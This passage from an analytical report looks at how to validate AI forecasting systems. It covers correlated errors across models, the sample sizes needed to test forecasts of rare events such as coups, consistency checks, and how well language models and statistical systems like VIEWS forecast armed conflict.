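Another approach is to give the AI the market price and ask only how the evidence should change it. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) did this for prediction markets about which words executives will say in earnings calls, then mixed the revised forecast with the original price, and accuracy improved. This is a sensible way to use an AI forecaster alongside a market, but the mixture should still have to beat the price alone.

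Where no market exists, the same regression works with the forecast the organisation would otherwise have used in place of the market price, such as a base rate or its own analysts' estimate. For coups, it is hard to find enough outcomes to run the regression.

### Why ten models may be worth fewer than two

Someone without a market price might ask ten AI forecasters instead and take comfort if they agree. How much that is worth depends on whether their errors are independent. If k forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

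Effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. Under this formula, ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ 7.3).

| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
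| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The equivalent number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between forecasters, so at a correlation of 0.7 a thousand more forecasters would add almost nothing. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between people in a crowd. The three models in that study had a correlation of 0.77, which by the formula makes them equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro says 1.3). After allowing for luck in the outcomes, which averaging cannot remove, the figure might be as high as 1.5.

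Repeated runs of one system are even more alike. Averaging ten runs of the AIA Forecaster improved its Brier score only from 0.118 to 0.114, and most of the benefit came from the first five. Switching to a competitor's model may also help less than a user hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base model, and also when each model is more accurate. Many AI forecasters use the same few leading models and search much of the same news, so they share the gaps in its coverage.

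Disease forecasting shows how much accuracy a combined forecast can lose when its models are biased or their errors are correlated. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined to forecast Covid-19 cases. If the models had been unbiased and their errors independent, the combined forecast would have reduced error by about 97% relative to a simple baseline, but the actual reduction was 34%.

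Developers can do better by choosing forecasters that make different mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to allocate five forecasts per question among models in a Metaculus tournament. Asking one model five times was never the best option, and the best mix used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a specially trained open model. Adding forecasters indiscriminately can make the combined forecast worse. In FutureEval, the combination of every bot did much worse than the top ten.

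Douven used a regression to set the weights for 15 models. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', largely regardless of their individual accuracy. This improved the Brier score from 0.313 for a simple average to 0.241, slightly better than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would have scored. One of Douven's formulas did almost as well with only two models, and it could never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%.

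Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. Both forecasts may rest on the same articles and the same assumptions about what governments will accept, so they should not be treated as independent evidence. A third AI forecaster would probably add less than an arms-control negotiator who knows how similar treaties came about.

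## Validating a forecaster when outcomes are few and slow

Testing a forecaster on events that haven't happened yet ensures that it hasn't seen the answers, and comparing its forecasts with the market price or the base rate shows whether they improve on it. Both checks need outcomes to score, and a ministry that wants forecasts of coups, wars or debt crises may see only a handful of these events in a year. Before starting a test, the ministry can calculate how long it will have to wait for a result.

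### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose the ministry puts the same questions to an AI forecaster and a baseline. For each question it takes the difference between their squared errors, then averages the differences. The number of independent questions it needs is:

Questions needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The standard deviation measures how much the differences vary from question to question, and the gap is the smallest average difference the ministry wants to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a gap of that size four times out of five.

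With an assumed standard deviation of 0.10, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes 784 questions. A ministry with 20 suitable questions a year would wait 39 years. A gap of 0.05 takes only about 31 questions, or a year and a half. The ministry could therefore use a small test to identify a bad forecaster, but not to choose between two good ones. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best language model on ForecastBench by 0.02, and the ministry would need nearly ten years to detect a gap of that size.

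Forecasts of rare events are even harder to validate. In the earlier coup example, a skilled forecaster identified a tenth of countries that had 55% of all coups, yet its Brier score was only 0.0009 better than the base rate's. The differences in score also vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.018, but the test would still need about 3,200 country-years, or 16 years of forecasts for every country in the world.

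Testing only how the forecaster ranks countries can be much quicker. The ministry counts how many of the next eight coups happen in the tenth of countries that the forecaster considered riskiest. If at least three do, luck is an unlikely explanation, since a random ranking would do that well only about 4% of the time. The skilled forecaster would pass about nine times in ten, and eight coups take about two years. But this test doesn't show whether the probabilities are right, and a random ranking is easy to beat. If a simple list of countries with recent coups captured 40% of the next ones, it would take about 84 coups, or 21 years, to show that a forecaster that captured 55% was better.

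All these figures are for independent questions. A ministry might try to enlarge its sample by asking ten questions about each crisis, such as whether the president will resign, whether the border will close and whether the currency will fall. A forecaster that misjudges the crisis will probably get several of them wrong. Suppose there are 200 questions in 20 groups of ten, and the differences in squared error have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. By the formula used earlier for correlated forecasters, each group counts as about 1.8 independent questions, and all 200 count as about 36.

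Asking more questions about the same crises hardly helps, because even a hundred questions about one crisis would provide less evidence than two independent questions. The ministry needs to test the forecaster on more crises, and even those may not be independent. Paleka and colleagues note in their paper on the pitfalls of testing AI forecasters that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic can affect nearly every question about the world.

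### Forecasts that outlast the model

Suppose in December 2026 an AI forecaster gives country X an 8% chance of a coup before the end of 2029. The ministry can score that forecast in January 2030, but by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times, and the score will apply to a model that nobody uses. The ministry can't fairly put the same question to the replacement, because its training text may report what happened. Retraining the replacement without the later text doesn't solve the problem because, as Zhang and Stadie point out, its cutoff would have to come before every test question, leaving it too out of date to stand in for the model in use.

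AI forecasters can change a lot in a year. The FutureEval bot team trailed the Pros by 20 points in spring 2025 and by about one point in spring 2026, so a ministry that relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the systems available a year later. Even short tests have this problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 on questions from May to July 2026. The model was a year old when the paper came out in November.

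Human forecasters don't have this problem to the same degree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made forecasts in mid-2022. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Most of these people can still make forecasts, so their scores are some guide to whom to ask next. But only 38 questions resolved in three years, and with the standard deviation assumed above, a test of that size would have 80% power only for gaps of at least 0.045.

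A ministry could store a model with openly available weights and run the same version for years. But it would give up every later improvement, and the model's background knowledge would go out of date even if its search results were current. Treating the developer's successive versions as a series is more practical. If four versions in a row have each beaten the baseline, that is decent evidence that the fifth will too, but only at horizons short enough for the earlier versions' forecasts to have resolved.

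Several substitutes for waiting on outcomes give some evidence about a forecaster sooner. Those below work on real questions, while simulated worlds, where researchers can replay events, are better suited to testing forecasts of what a policy would cause.

### Consistency checks

Probabilities must obey certain rules whatever happens. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and a coup by June can't be more likely than a coup by December. A tester can check whether forecasts follow these rules on the day they are made. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned ten such rules into an automated test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024).

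Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win and a 60% chance that the candidate will not. At prices matching these forecasts, a contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins costs 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if the candidate doesn't win costs 60 cents. A trader who sold one of each to the forecaster would receive $1.10 and pay out $1.00, making ten cents whoever won. In the paper's version, the forecaster's prices move as the trader trades. The trader's best strategy is to push them to about 45% and 55%, which earns about one cent for every dollar the forecaster puts up to fund the market. The paper counts any set of forecasts with at least that much guaranteed profit as a failure.

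Other rules link several questions. Suppose an AI forecaster gives these three probabilities for country X:

- The president dismisses the army chief by June: 40%.
- There is a coup this year if the president dismisses the army chief by June: 20%.
- The president dismisses the army chief by June and there is a coup this year: 15%.

The third figure should be the product of the first two, which is 8%. At least one of the three figures is wrong, but the rule alone isn't enough to tell which. The joint probability may be too high, or the chance of a coup after a dismissal may be 37.5%, which would matter a great deal to an embassy when the president dismisses the army chief.

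Some evidence suggests that consistent forecasters are also accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that resolved in 2024. Forecasters that broke the conditional rule above less often tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news reports. The simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, was a much less reliable guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively.

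Across all ten rules together, the models' inconsistency correlated with their Brier scores at 0.62 and 0.49. Their error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with Brier scores almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the relationship may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure of inconsistency had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66, but the sample of forecasters was small.

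Consistency checks may be more useful for finding a single model's weak answers. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. The models estimated, in separate requests, the chance of an event, the chance of each possible hidden cause, and the chance of the event given each cause. The last two kinds of estimate together imply a value for the first. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and implied estimates differed by less than two percentage points on average.

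Potash's problems had exact solutions, so accuracy was easy to measure. Within each model, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on the most inconsistent answers as on the most consistent ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because when two answers disagree, at least one must be wrong. Analysts can still use inconsistency to decide which forecasts to check first. However, the problems came with all the relevant evidence, so they tested reasoning rather than forecasting ability.

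Most models in Potash's study easily passed the simplest checks, but forecasters with search tools have more trouble. When the GPT-5.1 system forecast both an event and its opposite, the average squared error was 0.047, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%. This is probably because each question triggers its own search, so the two forecasts rest on different articles.

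Yuan and colleagues then compared ways of removing the inconsistencies. The table shows how some of these methods changed the forecaster's Brier score and its errors on sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100%. Negative figures are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained language model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
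| A formula moves them to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| A trained model reads the reasoning and revises the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

The first method removed every inconsistency and made the forecasts less accurate. A buyer who chose by consistency alone would have ranked it joint first. Consistency is also easy to fake, since a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the ten checks. A ministry can reasonably reject a system or recheck a forecast that fails the checks badly, but it shouldn't treat a pass as evidence of accuracy.

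The ministry can also check a forecast against its own later revisions. If a forecaster uses evidence properly, its revisions should be unpredictable, and their expected size depends on the first forecast, p:

Sum of squared revisions so far + current forecast × (1 − current forecast) = p × (1 − p), on average

For a forecast that starts at 10%, the right-hand side is 0.09. If it rises to 30% and then returns to 10%, the left-hand side is 0.17. One such swing may be justified, but an average well above the expected value across many questions shows that the forecaster overreacts to news. However, a forecaster that never changes its forecasts also passes this check. Replacing the model midway can also cause jumps unrelated to news.

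None of this evidence covers slow questions directly. In 2024, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve no later than 2028, and 3,000 consistency checks on them. If researchers save today's forecasts on those questions, they can test whether the more consistent systems were also more accurate several years ahead once the questions resolve.

### Early indicators

Evaluators can sometimes split a slow question into events that resolve sooner. Suppose an AI forecaster gives country X a 10% chance of a coup within three years, and a 20% chance that the government will fail to pay its soldiers at some point in the next six months. It would raise the coup forecast to 26% if the government missed a payment and lower it to 6% if it did not. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%.

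The ministry can work out how informative the indicator would be. The expected squared change in the coup forecast is 0.2 × 0.16² + 0.8 × 0.04² = 0.0064. The total uncertainty in a 10% forecast is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the indicator would resolve about 7% of it. This is a modest share, but an indicator that moved the forecast by only one point either way would resolve about 0.1%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest testing how well forecasters judge which questions are probative, meaning their answers should change people's view of a long-term risk.

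Indicators also supply more outcomes, since governments miss soldiers' pay more often than they are overthrown. But after six months the ministry learns only whether the 20% forecast was reasonable. The 26% and 6% forecasts depend on how unpaid wages lead to coups, which the indicator doesn't test. A forecaster could predict missed wages very well and still badly misjudge what soldiers do next.

Past cases can provide some evidence about the link between missed pay and coups. If 15 of 60 comparable governments that missed their soldiers' pay had a coup within three years, a forecast of 26% looks sensible. Without such cases, the ministry should record indicators such as missed pay separately and not count them as successful coup forecasts.

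### Scoring against experts or later forecasts

Another approach scores forecasters against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to try to forecast the outcome accurately.

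In one experiment, 1,284 online participants answered ten questions about outcomes less than a month away, including vaccinations, share prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. Another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score its forecasts. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values that participants considered possible, the group trying to match the panel did slightly worse (p = 0.03).

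The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to make an effort on questions that resolve quickly, but not that the panel is right about those that resolve slowly. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy, so that study could not measure accuracy in the same way.

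Karger and colleagues note that the method can fail if people copy a bias they expect in the other team, leave out information that the other team lacks, settle on an easy answer or collude. They argue that large teams reduce the problem of omitted information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it.

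These failures are more serious when the forecaster is an AI. Two copies of one model would predict each other almost perfectly while making the same mistakes. Scoring the AI against human experts avoids that problem but penalises it for being more accurate than they are. If the real risk of a coup is 20% and the experts' median is 8%, an AI forecast of 9% would score far better than one of 20%. Todd found that superforecasters recently underestimated progress in AI more than AI experts did, so scoring an AI against superforecasters on that subject would have rewarded forecasts that were too low.

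Later forecasts are a better standard for scoring an AI than forecasts made on the same day, because they use more evidence. Suppose one AI puts the three-year risk of a coup at 5% and another puts it at 15%. A year later, with soldiers unpaid, a panel of experts puts it at 25%. The squared distances from the panel's forecast are 0.04 and 0.01, so the second AI gets the better score two years before the forecast period ends. If the panel is unbiased, the average gap between the two AIs' scores will be the same as it would be with real outcomes. It will also take fewer questions to detect that gap, because the panel's forecasts vary less than outcomes that can only be 0 or 1.

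That condition is hard to meet. If the panel always underestimates coups, the ministry will select forecasters that underestimate them too. The panel also shouldn't see the forecasts it is helping to score, and a newer version of the same AI shouldn't be the judge, since it may make the same mistakes.

Market prices have their own weaknesses as a standard for slow questions. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports an experiment, with language models as traders, in which extending a market from four days to two years reduced participation from 74.9% to 16.9% and made prices less accurate. Traders have little reason to lock up money for two years without a return, and paying them interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Simulated traders may not behave like real ones, but real traders face the same incentive problem, so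 a ministry should be wary of treating the price in a two-year market with few traders as the truth.

### What is known about longer horizons

If none of these substitutes is convincing, a ministry can fall back on a forecaster's record over weeks and months and assume that some of the skill will carry over to longer forecasts. It should first choose a measure that accounts for how far ahead each forecast looks. If the annual risk of a coup is 2%, the risk is about 0.17% over a month and 5.9% over three years. A forecaster who always gave the base rate would have a Brier score of about 0.0017 on the monthly question and 0.055 on the three-year one. The second score is 33 times as high, even though the forecaster's skill is the same. A more useful measure is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes at each horizon.

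There is little evidence on how quickly that share falls for AI forecasters. On Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues found that AI and market forecasts were generally less accurate when made further from an event, but none were made years ahead.

*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) covers longer periods, using language models to combine economists' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. The combined forecasts were better than a simple average at one year, particularly for economic growth, but at two years the advantage shrank and was often not statistically significant. The paper attributes this to the poor quality of the economists' two-year forecasts, which gave the models little useful information. This is evidence that performance declines over longer periods, although combining experts' numbers is a narrower task than forecasting from news.

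*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports accuracy for geopolitical predictions up to five years ahead. From 12 months to 60 months, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 49.8%, and human accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 68.4% to 54.2%. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its five-year results can't come from a live test. They may include leaked answers, and a ministry shouldn't base a decision on them.

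Some benchmarks give slow questions very little weight in the overall score. *SocietyBench* (2026) gives questions less weight the further away their resolution dates are, because distant questions are noisier. Its time factor is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.04 × days), so a question 25 days away gets half the weight of an immediate one, and a question a year away gets about 6%. This is a sensible way to compare models quickly, but a high score would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting a year ahead.

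No live test longer than a year can have finished for AI forecasters released in 2026. In November, Alexander said researchers still need to learn how the forecasters' success declines on less familiar kinds of question.

Extrapolating from a system's short-term record can't give a precise estimate of its accuracy over several years. Suppose a system removes 12% of the baseline's error at six months and 8% at twelve. If this advantage keeps falling by four points every six months, it will be gone at two years. If it instead shrinks by a third every six months, it will be 1.6% at three years. It might also level off at 7%, because recent news loses its value quickly while facts such as a country's poverty or its history of coups stay relevant. The short-term record is consistent with all three possibilities. A ministry should therefore start from the base rate on a three-year question and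 treat any improvement on it as unproven.

### A validation plan for a ministry

A foreign ministry could begin a useful test within a month, although parts of it would take years to finish. The people who will use the forecasts should choose the questions, because questions chosen by the developer or taken from a benchmark tend to have plentiful data and quick answers. Desk officers could submit questions that their decisions depend on, such as whether to evacuate staff or renew an aid programme. Someone outside the team should check that each question has a deadline and a clear rule for resolving it. The ministry should also include quiet countries, or it will learn only how the forecaster behaves when people are already worried.

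The ministry should choose the baselines before it sees any AI forecasts. For most questions, these would be the base rate, a forecast of no change and the desk officers' own estimate, plus the market price where a good market exists. If the ministry chose a baseline afterwards, it could easily pick one that the AI happened to beat. It should also decide in advance which results would lead it to use, restrict or drop the system.

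Every forecast needs a dated record that nobody can change. The record should include the exact model version, the prompt, the pages the system retrieved, each run, and the final probability before and after any statistical correction. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, published some of this information in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents the probabilities and reasoning of three AI forecasting companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. The group notes that the dates of the forecasts differ, which would make a comparison of accuracy less fair, so the ministry should collect all its forecasts on the same day.

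When the developer releases a new version, the ministry should run both versions on the open questions for a few months. Two versions of one system usually give similar forecasts, so the differences between them vary less. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes 196 questions, a quarter of the earlier figure. The ministry should also ask a new set of three-year questions each year. Otherwise its later forecasts will come from newer models and have shorter horizons, and the ministry won't be able to separate the two effects.

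The analysis should compare forecasters on the same questions and give an interval for the difference between them, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does. That study also calculates a separate base rate for each group of questions. Because questions about the same crisis are related, the ministry can calculate its intervals by repeatedly drawing whole crises, rather than single questions, at random from its records.

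An evaluation needs to report results separately for each type of question and horizon. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* found that giving models news improved their accuracy in some subjects and reduced it in others, which an overall average would hide. When an average Brier score covers both rare and uncertain events, the uncertain ones dominate it. Paleka and colleagues' pitfalls paper gives an example with 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses scores 0.125. One that has no skill on the rare events but does moderately well on the coin tosses scores better, at about 0.10, even though the ministry might prefer the first.

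With few outcomes, calibration can even favour the less useful forecast. In the same paper's example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, a forecaster that gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster that gives five favourites a 10% chance each appears less well calibrated if one of them wins, because 20% of them won rather than 10%, but it is much more informative.

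After a year, the ministry's report might look like the table below. The figures are invented, but the intervals use the standard deviation and correlation assumed earlier. Negative differences mean the AI forecaster did better than the baseline.

| Type of question | Resolved questions | Difference in Brier score (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and summits within three months | 120, about 60 events | −0.030 (−0.052 to −0.008) | Better than the baseline |
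| Unrest within a year | 80, about 16 crises | −0.015 (−0.053 to 0.023) | Unclear |
| Coups and wars within a year | 40, with one coup | Too few events to estimate | Untested |
| Any event more than a year away | None | None | Untested |

The two untested rows should stay in each year's report until there are outcomes to fill them in, and the ministry should attach the relevant row to each forecast it circulates. An official who receives an 8% forecast of a coup by 2029 would then also learn that the system has no track record on coups or on any question that far ahead, even if it predicts next month's votes well.

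## Forecasting armed conflict

A ministry that wants warning of wars can already get statistical forecasts from public sources, so an AI forecaster is worth using for this purpose only if it adds something to them.

### Statistical early-warning systems

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University. Every month it forecasts how many people will die in each of the next 36 months in fighting that involves a government. It makes these forecasts for every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. The system uses machine learning to combine data on past violence, economies, climate, geography and political institutions.

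Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that governments and bodies such as the United Nations include forecasts like these in the dashboards their staff use to make decisions. Some use the forecasts to try to prevent a conflict from escalating or, more realistically, to prepare for the consequences.

ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and protest around the world, produces the Conflict Alert System (CAST). Each week, CAST forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every country and province for each of the next six four-week periods. It does not forecast deaths. Its inputs include recent violence nearby, peace agreements, population and infant mortality. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the high and low estimates around each forecast are based on the size of the system's past errors in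 that place. The dashboard shows each forecast beside the area's recent average, so users can see whether CAST forecasts a change.

### The record against "no change"

Wars tend to continue and peaceful countries tend to stay peaceful, so a forecast that next month will resemble this one is hard to beat. In the data that Hegre and colleagues use, 87% of country-months have no conflict deaths.

In an earlier VIEWS competition, researchers forecast changes in the number of deaths in African conflicts from October 2020 to March 2021. Always predicting no change beat most of their models on common measures of accuracy. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can* reports that combining the models produced a forecast significantly better than the average entry.

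Whether VIEWS beats the no-change rule can depend on the measure. In *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023), the no-change rule did worst on squared error, but it did better than VIEWS' combined model on a measure that uses absolute errors and adds a penalty for predicting the wrong direction.

An agency that chooses a forecasting system by its average absolute error could end up with one that never warns of anything. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of no conflict deaths next month and a 10% chance of 100. A forecast of zero has an average absolute error of 10, while a forecast of 10, the expected number, has one of 18. If the errors are squared, the forecast of 10 does better, with an average of 900 compared with 1,000 for the forecast of zero.

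Later comparisons are more favorable to VIEWS. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) found that the 2020 version of VIEWS beat the no-change rule by a wide margin on every measure except the Brier score, where the rule remained competitive. But past violence alone seems to account for much of what can be predicted about conflict. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only this history. It did almost as well as VIEWS' best model over 36 months, and better over the first three, although VIEWS had hundreds more variables.

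New wars are the hardest to forecast. Hegre and colleagues, several of whom run VIEWS, acknowledge that even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places. VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025). A fair baseline is the previous year's list, which might have been about as accurate.

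VIEWS forecast that Ukraine would have the most deaths in 2026 (28,300), followed by Palestine and Israel (7,700) and Sudan (4,300). Iran was not in the forecast's top ten. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the war soon spread across the region.

VIEWS's headline figures are averages over many possible futures, so this does not prove that it gave a war in Iran a low probability. An average of 1.2 deaths could mean one or two deaths in most months, or a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 120. An embassy would want to know which of these the forecast meant. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked 13 research teams to forecast probabilities for the full range of outcomes. Some of the entries simply reused each country's recent history, and their designers admitted that such models cannot predict an outbreak of conflict.

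*The geometry of conflict* (2026) suggests that forecasters probably can't reliably predict how violence will develop 12 months ahead. If so, the second and third years of a VIEWS forecast may mostly show which countries are prone to conflict and give little information about timing.

An AI forecaster that reads the news might be better at forecasting new wars, since troop movements and ultimatums appear there before anyone has died. Studies so far give only a little evidence that it would.

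### Forecasts from a country's name

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested what Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o can predict from their general knowledge of a country. Nemkova gave the models the name of a country and a 30-day period and asked whether deaths from armed conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 132 of the 660 cases, which covered 22 countries over 30 months.

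Nemkova also measured news coverage of each country's violence by dividing the number of English-language articles by the number of violent events that ACLED recorded. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, about 224 times as many. Nemkova classed seven countries with no more than two articles per event as under-covered and four with more than ten as over-covered.

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the under-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the over-covered ones, so it missed the five escalations that occurred, including Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories rather than forecast conflicts.

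For comparison, Nemkova fitted a logistic regression to eleven features of the violence in the preceding weeks, such as total deaths and whether the trend was rising. The inputs did not identify the country. Nemkova scored all the forecasters by F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that were right) and recall (the share of escalations that the forecaster predicted).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

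A perfect forecaster scores 1. The regression scored 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333. GPT-4o did no better on this measure than a forecaster that always predicts escalation, which would also have scored 0.333 (precision 20%, recall 100%).

Forecasters with similar F1 scores can differ in ways that matter to a user. In the under-covered countries, the regression scored 0.400 and Llama scored 0.403, but the regression gave 117 warnings, of which 34 were right, while Llama gave 210, of which 53 were right. An aid agency that can respond to only some warnings would prefer the regression.

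The table gives the number of warnings and correct warnings across all 660 cases, calculated from the rates in the study. The last column shows how many escalations the same number of random warnings would catch on average.

| Forecaster | Warnings | Escalations caught | Expected from random warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on recent violence | 256 | 78 | 51 |
| Rule: warn if deaths are already accelerating | 149 | 43 | 30 |
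| Llama, country name only | 456 | 110 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, country name only | 273 | 68 | 55 |
| Llama, with event counts | 201 | 42 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 154 | 24 | 31 |

GPT-4o and the regression gave about the same number of warnings, but the regression caught ten more escalations. Given only a country name, both language models did somewhat better than random warnings, because their training data included information about which countries are more violent.

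### How much the test proves

The main test is unfair to the language models because the regression was given the latest figures for deaths, while the models were given only a country's name and a date. Someone who knows only that deaths in a country surge in a quarter of months has no reason to give different answers for March and April. That person would also get the best F1 by always predicting escalation, since extra warnings raise recall without lowering expected precision. Llama's answers for the under-covered countries are roughly what we should expect from a forecaster with so little information.

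The yes-or-no format also hides how likely the models rated an escalation. Deaths surged in about 4% of the over-covered cases, so a well-calibrated forecaster that gave each case a 4% chance would answer "no" every time and miss all five surges. Half of the over-covered cases came from Belarus and Poland, where no escalation occurred. Because the group had only five escalations, one more correct warning would have raised recall by 20 percentage points.

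The study gives good evidence that the models' answers barely changed from month to month. Its per-country results imply that Llama gave the same answer every month for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o for 14.

The evidence that news coverage caused this is much weaker. Llama also predicted escalation every month in Ukraine, which had 1.1 million articles, and in Israel, which had the most coverage per event. It seems to have responded to a country's reputation for violence, regardless of how well English-language newspapers covered it. Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't establish a cause, because nobody outside the developers knows what text the models were trained on.

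The models are also old: both came out in 2024, and neither could search the web. Nemkova ran each model once and warns against applying the results to systems that retrieve information. The study is a reason not to ask a chatbot about next month's violence without giving it current information. It is weak evidence about the AI forecasters that matched superforecasters in 2026.

### What happens when models get evidence

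In a second test, Nemkova gave the models three months of ACLED's event counts. F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's warnings caught fewer escalations than random warnings would have.

The models still had worse information than the regression. They received counts of events, although the question was about deaths, and those counts ended before the weeks that the regression used. A model that treated a surge in the older counts as a warning may have been a month late. Even so, it is worrying that relevant figures made the forecasts worse.

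Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave the same two models much better evidence. For 310 cases in Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine, the models received conflict statistics, economic indicators, ratings of source quality and forecasts from two machine-learning models. They had to predict whether deaths would surge in the next 14 days, which happened in 65 cases. When they answered in one step, Llama scored an F1 of 0.278 and GPT-4o scored 0.028, because GPT-4o warned of only one of the 65 surges.

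The researchers then had Llama name the main source of its uncertainty, such as conflicting reports, and follow an instruction designed for that problem. This raised its F1 to 0.379. Instructions chosen at random worked nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.338. In 12 other countries, the full method scored 0.280, hardly better than the 0.260 Llama scored when answering in one step.

These gains look smaller beside a simple baseline. Always predicting a surge would have scored 0.347 on the main set of cases, within the 95% interval for Llama's best result (0.322 to 0.436). After statistical correction, Llama's Brier score was about 0.166 with every method, the same as giving every case the base rate of 21%. The extra steps made Llama more likely to predict a surge, but its confidence contained almost no information about which cases would escalate.

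An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), used news as well as numbers. It asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 to label the next month in five countries as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and to estimate the number of deaths. Without news, GPT-4 labelled Sudan correctly 75% of the time, but its other scores show that it gave Sudan the same label every month.

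With news summaries and recent death counts, GPT-4's average error in forecasting monthly deaths fell from 218 to 94 for Israel and from 176 to 97 for Iran, but rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia. The share of correct labels did not improve for any of the five countries.

The study is too unreliable to show how much news helps. GPT-4's results for Ethiopia are identical with and without news on every measure, to as many as four decimal places, and several of its results for Israel with news match those of Llama 2 without news. Someone may have copied figures into the wrong place.

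### Newer models and the 2026 war in Iran

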